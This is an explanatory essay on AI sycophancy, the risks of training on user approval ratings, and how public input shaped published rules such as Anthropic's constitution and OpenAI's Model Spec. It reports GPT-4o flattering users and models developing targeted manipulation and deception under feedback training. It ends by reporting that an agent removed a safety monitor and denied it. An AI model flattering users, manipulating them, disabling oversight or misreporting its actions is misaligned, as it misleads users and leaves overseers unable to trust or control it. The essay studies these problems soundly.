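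OpenAI's tests missed the problem. Its standard evaluations looked good, but none of those it required before a launch measured sycophancy, even though the Model Spec explicitly discouraged it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the company hadn't asked them to look for sycophancy. In an A/B test, the small share of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. OpenAI launched the update based on that result and later called this "the wrong call". The A/B test was hardly an independent check, because it measured thumbs ratings and usage, among other things, and so relied partly on the same kind of approval that the company had just trained the model to win.

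OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on the Sunday after the release and began restoring the earlier version on Monday. It then promised to test for sycophancy before launches and to let problems such as deception or unreliability block a launch even when A/B test results look good. It also said it would give more weight to hands-on testing and might let volunteers try some models early. In its first statement, quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

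OpenAI did not promise to stop using thumbs ratings, which it described as often useful. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher whose reaction appears in *gpt 4o sycophancy post mortem*, thought that using them at all was risky because nobody understands all the ways this can go wrong.

OpenAI called its diagnosis an early assessment, and the update changed several things at once, including how the model used memory. It is therefore unclear how much of the sycophancy came from the ratings. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) provides better evidence that ratings alone can do harm. In its experiments, models trained on feedback from simulated users developed harmful behavior aimed at particular users. Real users might respond differently, but these results don't depend on a company's account of its own mistake.

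### Do people prefer an AI that agrees with them?

Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, cite an international survey in which people mentioned truthfulness more often than any other value when asked what they expected of AI. They then tested how people rate a more truthful assistant. They compared four versions of one model: an "objective" version instructed to put accuracy ahead of agreement, two versions instructed to be sycophantic, and an unmodified version. When a user repeatedly pushed the model toward a wrong answer on a standard test, the objective version was right 82 percent of the time, the unmodified one 60 percent and the most sycophantic one 9 percent.

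In two experiments with about 200 people each, participants either discussed policies such as a four-day workweek or got feedback on emails they had written. They found the objective version less respectful and less satisfying than the others, but they weren't necessarily rejecting accuracy. They never saw the test results, and an assistant that disagrees with people about their opinions or their own writing may simply seem rude. The objective version's feedback also didn't lead to detectably better emails, so participants had little reason to put up with it.

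Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, had 500 people talk to three unlabeled AIs, one sycophantic, one neutral and one challenging, and choose which to continue with. The sycophantic one was chosen by 54.6 percent, most often because it understood them best or was easiest to talk to. Those who chose the challenging one tended to say it gave the most objective advice. In a separate survey, however, other people had said they valued emotional support and validation much more from friends and family than from AI.

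People seem to dislike an AI that opposes them, but most don't want one that agrees with everything. In Naveed and Fain's experiments, the two sycophantic versions earned no higher ratings than the unmodified model. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) found that people considered a more sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable than an ordinary one. They were also somewhat less willing to use it again when their answer could determine which chatbot they got, though the evidence for this was weaker. The ordinary chatbot already took the user's side more than half the time.

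### What agreement does to people's judgment

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), 800 Americans discussed a real quarrel from their lives with an AI that either endorsed or disapproved of what they had done. Those whose actions it endorsed rated themselves 25 percent more in the right and were 10 percent less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship. They also rated the AI's replies 9 percent higher in quality and were 13 percent more likely to say they would return. Participants often described the sycophantic AI as "objective" or "fair".

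The experiment had no group that talked to a neutral AI or to no AI, so it can't show whether flattery made people more stubborn, or criticism made them more apologetic, than they would otherwise have been. The researchers also didn't know who had been at fault in each quarrel. Two related experiments used imaginary conflicts in which online readers had judged the person to be in the wrong, and sycophantic replies again made participants surer that they were right.

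Conlon and Schwardmann had 1,500 participants each make 10 of 30 kinds of decisions, such as how to invest or how much money to give a stranger. Participants first said which way they were leaning, and then some consulted a chatbot while others got no advice. The chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if the argument supported the user's leaning. Yet the gap between people who leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations smaller among those who consulted the chatbot than among those who got no advice. Of 249 researchers asked to predict the result, 82 percent expected the gap to widen.

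This probably happened because the chatbot also gave people useful information. Their accuracy improved on problems with a correct answer, and Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that users expect some flattery and discount it. Making the chatbot more sycophantic weakened the effect, but people did not end up significantly further apart than with no chatbot.

Users can't discount flattery they don't notice, though. In *Invisible Saboteurs* (Bo et al., 2025), 24 people solved technical problems with two chatbots, one of them sycophantic. Most couldn't tell the two apart and rated both highly. A chatbot can also mislead people through the evidence it selects. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026), participants tried to discover a hidden rule about numbers. An ordinary chatbot tended to give users examples that confirmed what they already believed, and only 5.9 percent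 of those who used it found the rule, compared with 29.5 percent of those who saw random examples that fit the rule.

These findings are compatible if the effect of agreement depends on what a person needs from the AI. Someone deciding how to invest can learn from a chatbot that flatters her if it also mentions the risks. But someone who wants to know whether she wronged her sister needs to hear her sister's point of view, and Cheng and colleagues found that sycophantic replies were less likely to mention the other person's point of view.

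### High ratings for conversations people may regret

Experiments can't show how often such problems arise in ordinary use. In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Sharma, McCain and colleagues from Anthropic and elsewhere used AI classifiers to examine 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude. They looked for conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, replace her moral judgment with the AI's, or lead her to act against her own values. In some, Claude confirmed elaborate theories of persecution. In others, it labeled someone's partner "toxic" or wrote romantic messages that the user apparently sent word for word. The most common severe problem, a serious risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand.

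The researchers then examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated. Those with a moderate or severe risk of any of the three problems received a higher share of thumbs-ups than average. Among conversations with signs of actual harm, users gave far fewer thumbs-ups than average if they had acted on Claude's advice or adopted its moral judgments against their own values, often with signs of regret. But users who had apparently adopted false beliefs and acted on them still gave more than average, presumably because they didn't know the beliefs were false.

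These comparisons don't show that users liked the risky parts. Each rating covers a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same person would have rated a more cautious reply. Someone who struggles to write a difficult message may also be glad of the help and never regret it. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that the ratings could reflect a lasting wish to defer to the AI.

They also tested whether a preference model would pass this taste on to a chatbot. They wrote 360 prompts designed to provoke risky replies, generated 32 replies to each, and had a model trained to favor helpful, honest and harmless answers pick the best. Its choices were about as likely to be risky as replies picked at random, so this preference model neither amplified nor corrected the pattern in the thumbs ratings.

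### The defense of behavioral data

A company can't survey people about a need that neither it nor they have noticed. OpenAI said one of its biggest lessons from the GPT-4o episode was that many people had begun asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it had seen much less of a year earlier. It also recognized the sycophancy within two days by monitoring how people used the new model and what they said about it. People who chose a sycophantic AI because they felt understood may also have had a real need that the survey about friends and machines didn't reveal.

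Defenders can also blame the way companies measure behavior. A thumbs-up combines accuracy, kindness and convenience in one click, and users usually give it before they have tried the advice. Ratings can also change as people keep using an AI. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) had 2,028 British adults talk to an AI every weekday for four weeks. Some versions acted like a friend, with simulated emotions and personal disclosures, and others were cold and formal. In the first session, people rated the friendly versions 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the difference had shrunk to 4 points. Ratings from the first session alone would have greatly overstated how much people liked the friendly versions in the long run.

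But a longer period doesn't help if the company measures the wrong thing. People who used the friendly versions felt sadder when conversations ended, and the difference grew over the month even as those versions lost their appeal. They also became more inclined to seek AI companionship in future, although four weeks of use did not detectably improve their psychological or social health. A company that counted how often people came back might therefore conclude that they valued the AI more and more.

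Trends across the industry are mixed. Conlon and Schwardmann tested 102 other models and found no increase in sycophancy over time, which suggests that competition for users isn't steadily making it worse. But Kirk and colleagues tested 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that newer ones were more inclined to act like friends, with scores rising by almost a point a year on a 10-point scale.

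### Delayed ratings and other repairs

One proposed fix is to have people rate advice after they learn how it turned out. Suppose a shopping assistant tells a customer that a cheap laptop can run her design software. She gives the reply a thumbs-up, but she would give it a thumbs-down a week later, when the software crashes. Waiting for real outcomes would be slow, so *RLHS* (2025) proposes simulating them. Raters read a plausible account of what happened next before they judge the reply, and developers train the model on those judgments.

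In simulations of three kinds of consulting and in experiments with people, this training left users better off than training on immediate ratings did, and users remained highly satisfied. This is the most direct test of delayed ratings described so far, and it supports the view that timing is part of the problem. But the method depends on predicting outcomes correctly. That is fairly easy when the advice is about a laptop and much harder when it is about leaving a husband, because the consequences take years and depend on other people. The researchers acknowledge that a simple simulation may not be enough in complicated cases.

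Warning users is easier, but the labels tested so far have shown little benefit. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) tested several and found that they changed how people saw the AI but not how much it influenced them. Cheng and colleagues found something similar when they told some people that a reply came from an AI and others that it came from a human. People who thought it came from an AI trusted it less, but its flattery affected their judgment just as much.

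Companies could also collect a small amount of better evidence and use it to interpret the rest. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest that even limited data beyond engagement could help a company learn which kinds of content are like chips and which are like salad. A chatbot developer could ask a random sample of users, a month after Claude or ChatGPT drafted a message for them, whether they were glad they had sent it. If their answers differed from their original ratings mainly in conversations about relationships, the developer could give ratings less weight in those conversations and keep using them for computer code. This would still miss falsehoods that users never discover, so the developer would also need to check the facts without relying on users' approval.

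## What public input changed in published rules for AI behavior

A company can ask the public to help write rules for its AI instead of inferring them from how people use a chatbot. Anthropic and OpenAI have each tried this with about 1,000 people. Anthropic's participants wrote and voted on general principles, while OpenAI's ranked answers to particular prompts. In both projects, researchers had to turn the responses into rules, and the rules left out some of what people wanted.

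### Principles from 1,002 Americans

Anthropic trains its chatbot, Claude, partly through *Constitutional AI*, in which a language model compares possible replies and picks the one that better fits a written list of principles called a constitution. Anthropic had drawn its own list from sources such as the United Nations' Universal Declaration of Human Rights. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) tested a list written by the public instead. The researchers, from Anthropic and the nonprofit Collective Intelligence Project, recruited 1,002 American adults who matched the population on age, gender, income and region. They excluded people who had never read about or discussed generative AI, because a pilot without this filter had produced poor data.

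Participants used Polis, a website where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and can add statements for others to vote on. The researchers supplied the first 21 statements, seven of them based on Anthropic's constitution. Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. After the researchers removed duplicates, nonsense, and hateful or irrelevant entries, 275 statements remained.

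Some of these removals depended on what chatbots could do at the time. The researchers cut "The AI should report illegal activity" because Claude had no way to report anything. AI agents can now send emails, so someone would have to find out whether the public agrees with the statement.

The researchers didn't simply keep the most popular statements. Software first sorted participants into groups that tended to vote alike, and found two. The researchers then gave each statement a score for *group-aware consensus*, which multiplies the shares of each group that agree:

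consensus = P(agree, group A) × P(agree, group B)

Suppose group A has 800 members and group B has 200 (invented numbers):

| | Group A agrees | Group B agrees | Everyone | Consensus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement 1 | 86% | 86% | 86% | 0.74 |
| Statement 2 | 95% | 50% | 86% | 0.48 |

Both statements have the same overall support, but only the first would have made the list, because the cutoff turned out to be 0.723. This rule stops a large group from outvoting a small one. It also excludes statements the groups disagree on, and those probably cover the questions where a developer most needs the public's guidance.

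Anthropic's own constitution contained 95 distinct ideas, so the researchers took the public's highest-scoring statements until they also had 95. They wanted a fair comparison, and they worried that the training method might not work as well with a list of a very different length. Three people then separately merged statements with much the same meaning and settled their differences by discussion. The researchers also reworded the statements as instructions. For example, "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful".

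### A model trained on the public's list

About half the ideas in the public's list also appeared in Anthropic's. The public's list emphasized objectivity, clear answers and adapting to people with disabilities more than Anthropic's did. More than half of the public's principles described something the AI should do, while Anthropic's list focused on what it should avoid.

Huang and colleagues trained two models that differed only in which list they used. The models scored within half a point of each other on tests of general knowledge and school mathematics. On a test of social stereotypes, the model trained on the public's list was less biased in all nine categories. Human raters found the two about equally helpful but slightly preferred the standard model on harmlessness. That margin was barely significant and corresponds to winning about 53 percent of comparisons.

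The models also handled some controversial questions differently. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public's model explained the evidence that it was real, while the standard model refused to answer. The researchers wrote these prompts to bring out differences, so the examples don't show how often the models would differ in ordinary use.

On questions taken from American opinion polls, the model trained on the public's principles gave answers that were 2 to 3 percentage points less representative of Americans than the standard model's. This held for every political group, from very conservative to very liberal. Huang and colleagues think this happened because the model trained on public input declined to give an opinion more often, as one might expect from a model trained to be impartial.

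Following the public's rules for AI can make a model sound less like the public. Participants had said how they wanted a chatbot to behave, and many people who hold strong political opinions presumably don't want a chatbot to have them. A developer who judged success by how closely a model's answers matched people's own would still have counted this as a failure.

When Anthropic released Claude 3 in March 2024, it added a principle about respecting disability rights to Claude's constitution and credited this research, but the public's list as a whole remained an experiment.

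### From ranked answers to proposed rules

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes an exercise that started from cases. About 1,000 people in 19 countries took part, roughly a third of them in the United States. They had to be able to read English but could explain their choices in their native language. Each reviewed 5 to 20 prompts on subjects where people might reasonably disagree about the best reply, such as whether a universal basic income would help the American economy.

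For each prompt, participants ranked four answers and explained their ranking. OpenAI generated three of the answers to represent different opinions about how to reply, and added a fourth from GPT-4o. Participants also rated criteria that a good answer might meet, and could write their own criteria.

Participants never reviewed the Model Spec itself. To compare their views with it, OpenAI had a model, GPT-5 Thinking, read the Spec and rank the same four answers according to it. On average, participants agreed with this "Model Spec Ranker" about 80 percent of the time. If OpenAI counted pairs of answers, that would mean agreement on just under five of the six pairs for each prompt, compared with an average of three for a random ranking.

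The figure is encouraging, but it doesn't isolate support for the Spec. OpenAI acknowledges that the Ranker had already been trained on human preference data, so it may have agreed with people partly because it could predict what they would like, regardless of what the Spec required. OpenAI could check this by having the same model rank the answers without the Spec. If agreement stayed near 80 percent, the Spec would explain little of it.

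Agreement was high on honesty, humility, fairness and objectivity. Disagreement was mostly about what the model should be willing to say, particularly on politics, sexual or graphic material, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

OpenAI tried two ways of turning these gaps into proposed changes to the Spec. In the automated version, a reasoning model looked for patterns in the disagreements and drafted changes. The Ranker then reranked the answers under each draft, and OpenAI kept the drafts that brought its rankings closer to the participants'. In the other version, a researcher read participants' responses and drafted changes, and a reasoning model then checked whether participants' written explanations supported, contradicted or didn't address each change.

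The researcher caught things that the automated method missed. In one conversation, the researcher inferred that participants would want the model to recognize an indirect sign of suicidal intent. The automated method can process hundreds of thousands of rankings, far more than a person can read, but its results depend on how one model interprets the Spec.

Both methods infer a general rule from people's verdicts on particular answers, but a single verdict can have several explanations. Suppose a participant prefers an answer that argues for a carbon tax over one that refuses to take sides. She may think chatbots should write persuasive political essays on request, or she may just support a carbon tax or have found the refusal preachy. Her explanation may help distinguish these reasons, but showing her the proposed rule would be the surest way to find out. OpenAI agrees that confirming a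 proposal would require going back to people and asking them about it directly, which it did not do.

### What OpenAI adopted and refused

OpenAI staff then weighed the proposals against the company's safety policy, product changes already under way, and risks that the rankings couldn't show, such as whether a permissive rule would allow mass manipulation. OpenAI distinguished changes of principle from clarifications, where participants wanted something the company already intended but had expressed unclearly in the Spec. It also said that rules higher in the Spec's order of authority were less likely to change.

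The main adopted change concerned political persuasion. OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025) reproduces the wording. The earlier text allowed "general persuasive political content" that did not exploit the characteristics of an individual or group to manipulate them. The new text allows political content for "an unspecified or broad audience" under the same condition, regardless of the topic, politician or party. A reader of the old rule might have thought that an essay in favor of a named candidate wasn't "general" enough, but the new rule clearly allows one.

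LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) names the same change and the same two areas where OpenAI did not do what many participants wanted:

| Subject | What many participants favored | OpenAI's decision |
|---|---|---|
| Political content tailored to particular people or groups | Allowing more of it | Not adopted, because of the risk of individualized targeting on a large scale |
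| Erotica for consenting adults | Allowing it | Deferred until OpenAI had done more research and built safeguards |

According to OwnYourAI, OpenAI had already intended to allow erotica for adults, so it agreed with participants on the aim but put off acting on it. It overruled them on tailored political content. The change that went through made an existing policy clearer. In this exercise, public input had the most effect where the company already agreed with the public.

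The refusal could still be right. Participants may have answered sincerely, but someone who saw one user ask for one tailored message had no particular reason to imagine a campaign sending millions of them. OpenAI lists this among the study's limitations, noting that people judged answers in isolation, without weighing one principle against another. For example, they considered erotica without considering children's safety or users' emotional dependence.

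But if that was the problem, OpenAI could have told the same people about mass targeting and asked whether they still wanted a more permissive rule. The company would have had public support for its refusal if most had changed their minds, and otherwise would have known that it was overruling a considered view rather than a hasty one. Anyone who defends surveys as a way to give people a say, and not merely to avoid a backlash, should find this missing step the weakest part of the exercise. OpenAI also worries that the process may not seem legitimate because people can't easily follow what its many automated parts do.

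### Do people's reasons predict their rankings?

In January 2026, OpenAI researchers published *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), which contains about 15,000 of the criteria that the same participants had written and rated, covering 986 prompts. Participants had rated each criterion from −10 (an answer should avoid this) to 10 (an answer should do this). The researchers released a full list, which includes contradictory criteria, and a condensed list with about four compatible criteria per prompt.

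The condensed list can leave out a lot. In one prompt, a manager says that women are too emotional for leadership and asks how to avoid hiring them without being sued. One of the full criteria is that the model should "state a clear moral objection", and another is that it should stay neutral and nonjudgmental. The condensed list omits both. It includes only warning of legal penalties, challenging the stereotype, mentioning the business advantages of women in leadership, and not encouraging advertising for men only. A model that followed it would explain that the plan is risky and rests on a false belief, but might never say that it is morally wrong.

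The scoring method also involves a decision about who counts. In the full version, each criterion that an answer satisfies contributes:

contribution = average rating × (number of raters)^(1/4)

The researchers weighted each criterion by multiplying its average rating by the fourth root of the number of people who rated it. They chose this formula to give more weight to criteria with more raters, though not in proportion, and they say it isn't necessarily the best one. Because nobody else saw the criteria that participants wrote themselves, each of those had only one rater, and a single person with a strong opinion can carry as much weight as 16 people with a moderate one. For example, if one person gives her own criterion a 10, its weight is 10 × 1 = 10. A criterion that 16 people rate 5 on average has the same weight, 5 × 2 = 10, because the fourth root of 16 is 2.

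They then tested whether the scores predicted what people prefer. For 140 of the prompts, 982 people (685 from the original study and 297 new participants) ranked three answers: the one that participants in the original study had liked best, a rewrite meant to satisfy more of the criteria, and a rewrite meant only to be clearer and more helpful. When two answers had different scores, a participant preferred the higher-scoring one a little over 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. When the researchers combined everyone's rankings into one ranking per prompt, the scores ordered about 75 percent of the pairs correctly.

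The second figure is higher because combining people's rankings removes individual disagreement. Some of the error in predicting individuals therefore comes from people wanting different things, which no single set of criteria could fix. Some may also come from people leaving out reasons or giving reasons that didn't drive their choices. The criteria are a usable guide to a group's preferences but a poor guide to an individual user's, much like the answers to moral dilemmas in the experiments on conduct.

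Hitzig and colleagues say the criteria represent participants' views, not OpenAI's. They add that a higher score isn't always better, because what the crowd wants may conflict with principles such as safety or intellectual freedom. They offer the data as a way to study disagreement and diagnose models, so publishing the criteria did not commit OpenAI to following them.

### Who approves the text

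OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes how the company generally revises the document. Anyone at the company can propose an edit, dozens of employees have contributed text, and staff from several departments approve the final version. OpenAI says it has made many changes in response to public feedback, which it gathers through forms, published criticism, and exercises like the one in 2025. Other changes usually come from problems staff notice in testing, revised safety policies, and new products.

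The public can therefore suggest changes but can't approve or block them. Awad and colleagues similarly wanted the Moral Machine's results to inform the people who write the rules, but they had in mind public officials, whom voters can remove.

OpenAI reorganized the Spec in October 2026. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* attributes the rewrite to the growing ability of OpenAI's models, which now take more consequential actions and meet situations that their instructions don't cover. OpenAI built the new text around five values. It wants models to be faithful to what people intend, limit harm, be honest and open, help people choose and act for themselves, and take care in their work. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company is asking the public where it disagrees with how the new text balances these values.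 These people are responding to a finished text, whereas participants in the 2025 exercise saw no rules and Anthropic's 1,002 participants started from little more than 21 examples.

When people comment on a rule that is already written, they can object to the rule itself, and nobody has to guess what principle lay behind their verdict on a case. But people who read a long technical document and write to the company about it are unlikely to resemble the company's users. Mowshowitz (2026), one such reader, went through the changes line by line in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and objected that the company had treated passages about curiosity and loving humanity as matters of style and cut them. His criticism is better informed than a ranking of four answers, but it is the opinion of one unusually attentive person.

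### Instructions, impulses and second thoughts

The Spec also offers an answer to the dispute over which preferences should count, because it has to specify what a model should do when a user's request, habits and interests conflict.

It is based on a *chain of command*, which in the October 2025 version gave every instruction a level of authority (OpenAI, 2025). Rules that nobody outside the company can override, such as those against contributing to catastrophic risks, rank highest. OpenAI's instructions for particular products or groups of users come next, followed by those of developers who build on its models, and then those of users. Guidelines on matters such as tone come last.

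Users can change the lower-level rules, but the kind of evidence required depends on the rule. An indirect sign of what the user wants can be enough to override a guideline. For example, if a user asks the model to talk like a realistic pirate, it may swear even though the user never mentioned swearing. But the model may depart from the rules on truthfulness and objectivity only if the user explicitly tells it to, and OpenAI says these rules shouldn't "quietly drift based on vibes".

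This split between stated and revealed preferences is sensible. If a model wrongly infers from someone's history that she likes short answers, it can do little damage. But if it infers that she likes to hear she is right, and adjusts its facts to suit, it would repeat the GPT-4o episode for that user. Requiring an explicit request protects her, because few people would type "lie to me when I'm wrong", even if they tend to give flattery a thumbs-up.

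In the 2026 version, OpenAI said more about what a user would want on reflection. In a passage Mowshowitz quotes, it says that a model that reads instructions literally, or aims for immediate approval, fails people in situations they didn't foresee. OpenAI also rejects having the model privately decide what someone "really" wants, because that replaces the person's judgment with the model's. It therefore has the model consider how the user might respond to relevant information or a chance to think, and raise this with the user when appropriate. The model must not treat its forecast as "a decision the user has already made".

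The example is an angry email that the user might later regret. Under this rule, the model can point out that she may regret it and help her think it over, but the decision remains hers. A considered preference gives the model a reason to speak up but no authority to act. The rule is close to Yudkowsky's advice to accept a friend's answer once the friend has heard the argument. It also avoids the main weakness of theories of considered preference, their reliance on predictions that can't be checked, because the user can say whether the model's prediction is right.

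The rule works less well when there is no time to ask, or when an agent has been working alone for hours and faces many small choices. Checking every choice would make the agent useless, but without checking, it has to predict what people want. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) notes a new subsection on how past conversations and memories should inform a model's understanding of what people intend. An agent that can't ask will presumably rely on this evidence, which brings all the difficulties of inferring a preference from behavior.

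In its January 2026 constitution for Claude, Anthropic takes a similar view of users' interests. It wants Claude to consider a person's request, the deeper goal behind it, and their long-term well-being, while respecting their right to make their own decisions. It accepts that people will rely on Claude in ways they would endorse on reflection. Someone who asks for code, for instance, may not want to learn how to write it. But Anthropic doesn't want Claude to encourage dependence that isn't in the person's interest.

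The companies differ more in how they try to produce this behavior. Mowshowitz describes OpenAI's document as principles and rules of action, and Anthropic's as an attempt to shape character and virtue, and he thinks the contrast may have grown. The public can inspect and dispute a rule more easily than a character trait. People can vote on whether a chatbot should write political messages for a broad audience, but if they voted on whether it should have good judgment, it would be harder for them to know what they were voting for. Neither company put its document to a public vote.

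### From the written rule to the model's choices

Even a rule that the public wrote and approved matters only if it changes what the model does. OpenAI said in both 2025 and 2026 that its models do not yet fully reflect the Spec, and gave several reasons. Training may lag behind the text or accidentally teach something that conflicts with it, as when GPT-4o became sycophantic even though the Spec discouraged sycophancy. Training also can't cover every situation. A model may also give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons, then behave differently in a new situation.

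Asking a model about its values isn't a reliable check of how it behaves. Huang and colleagues couldn't directly measure whether their model followed the public's constitution. Part of their evidence was that the model tended to agree with principles from that constitution when shown them, while the standard model tended not to. That suggests training had some effect, but agreeing with a principle doesn't show that the model follows it, and people who endorse a principle often judge cases differently.

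In *Alignment Revisited*, Gu and colleagues gave four language models forced choices about general principles and about concrete scenarios. They found that a small change in the prompt could often reverse a model's choice. Two developers testing whether a model had adopted a written value might therefore reach opposite conclusions if they worded the question slightly differently.

Forcing a choice may create some of this gap. When Khan and colleagues gave GPT-4o a neutral option, its apparent ranking of lives by nationality disappeared. If a model's answer is that all lives count equally, and it then has to pick one of two people to save, either pick will seem to contradict that answer. Testers should include an option to decline in both kinds of question before they call a difference an inconsistency, though they should still expect to find real inconsistencies.

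OpenAI has published a set of test scenarios that covers as many of the Spec's provisions as possible, and reports that newer models comply with more of them. Testing models on scenarios is better than asking them about principles, but it mostly produces answers about cases. An agent's conduct can be checked more directly, because the agent leaves a record of what it did. According to Constantin, OpenAI disclosed in October 2026 that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied it, so the agent's own account would have misled anyone who relied on it.
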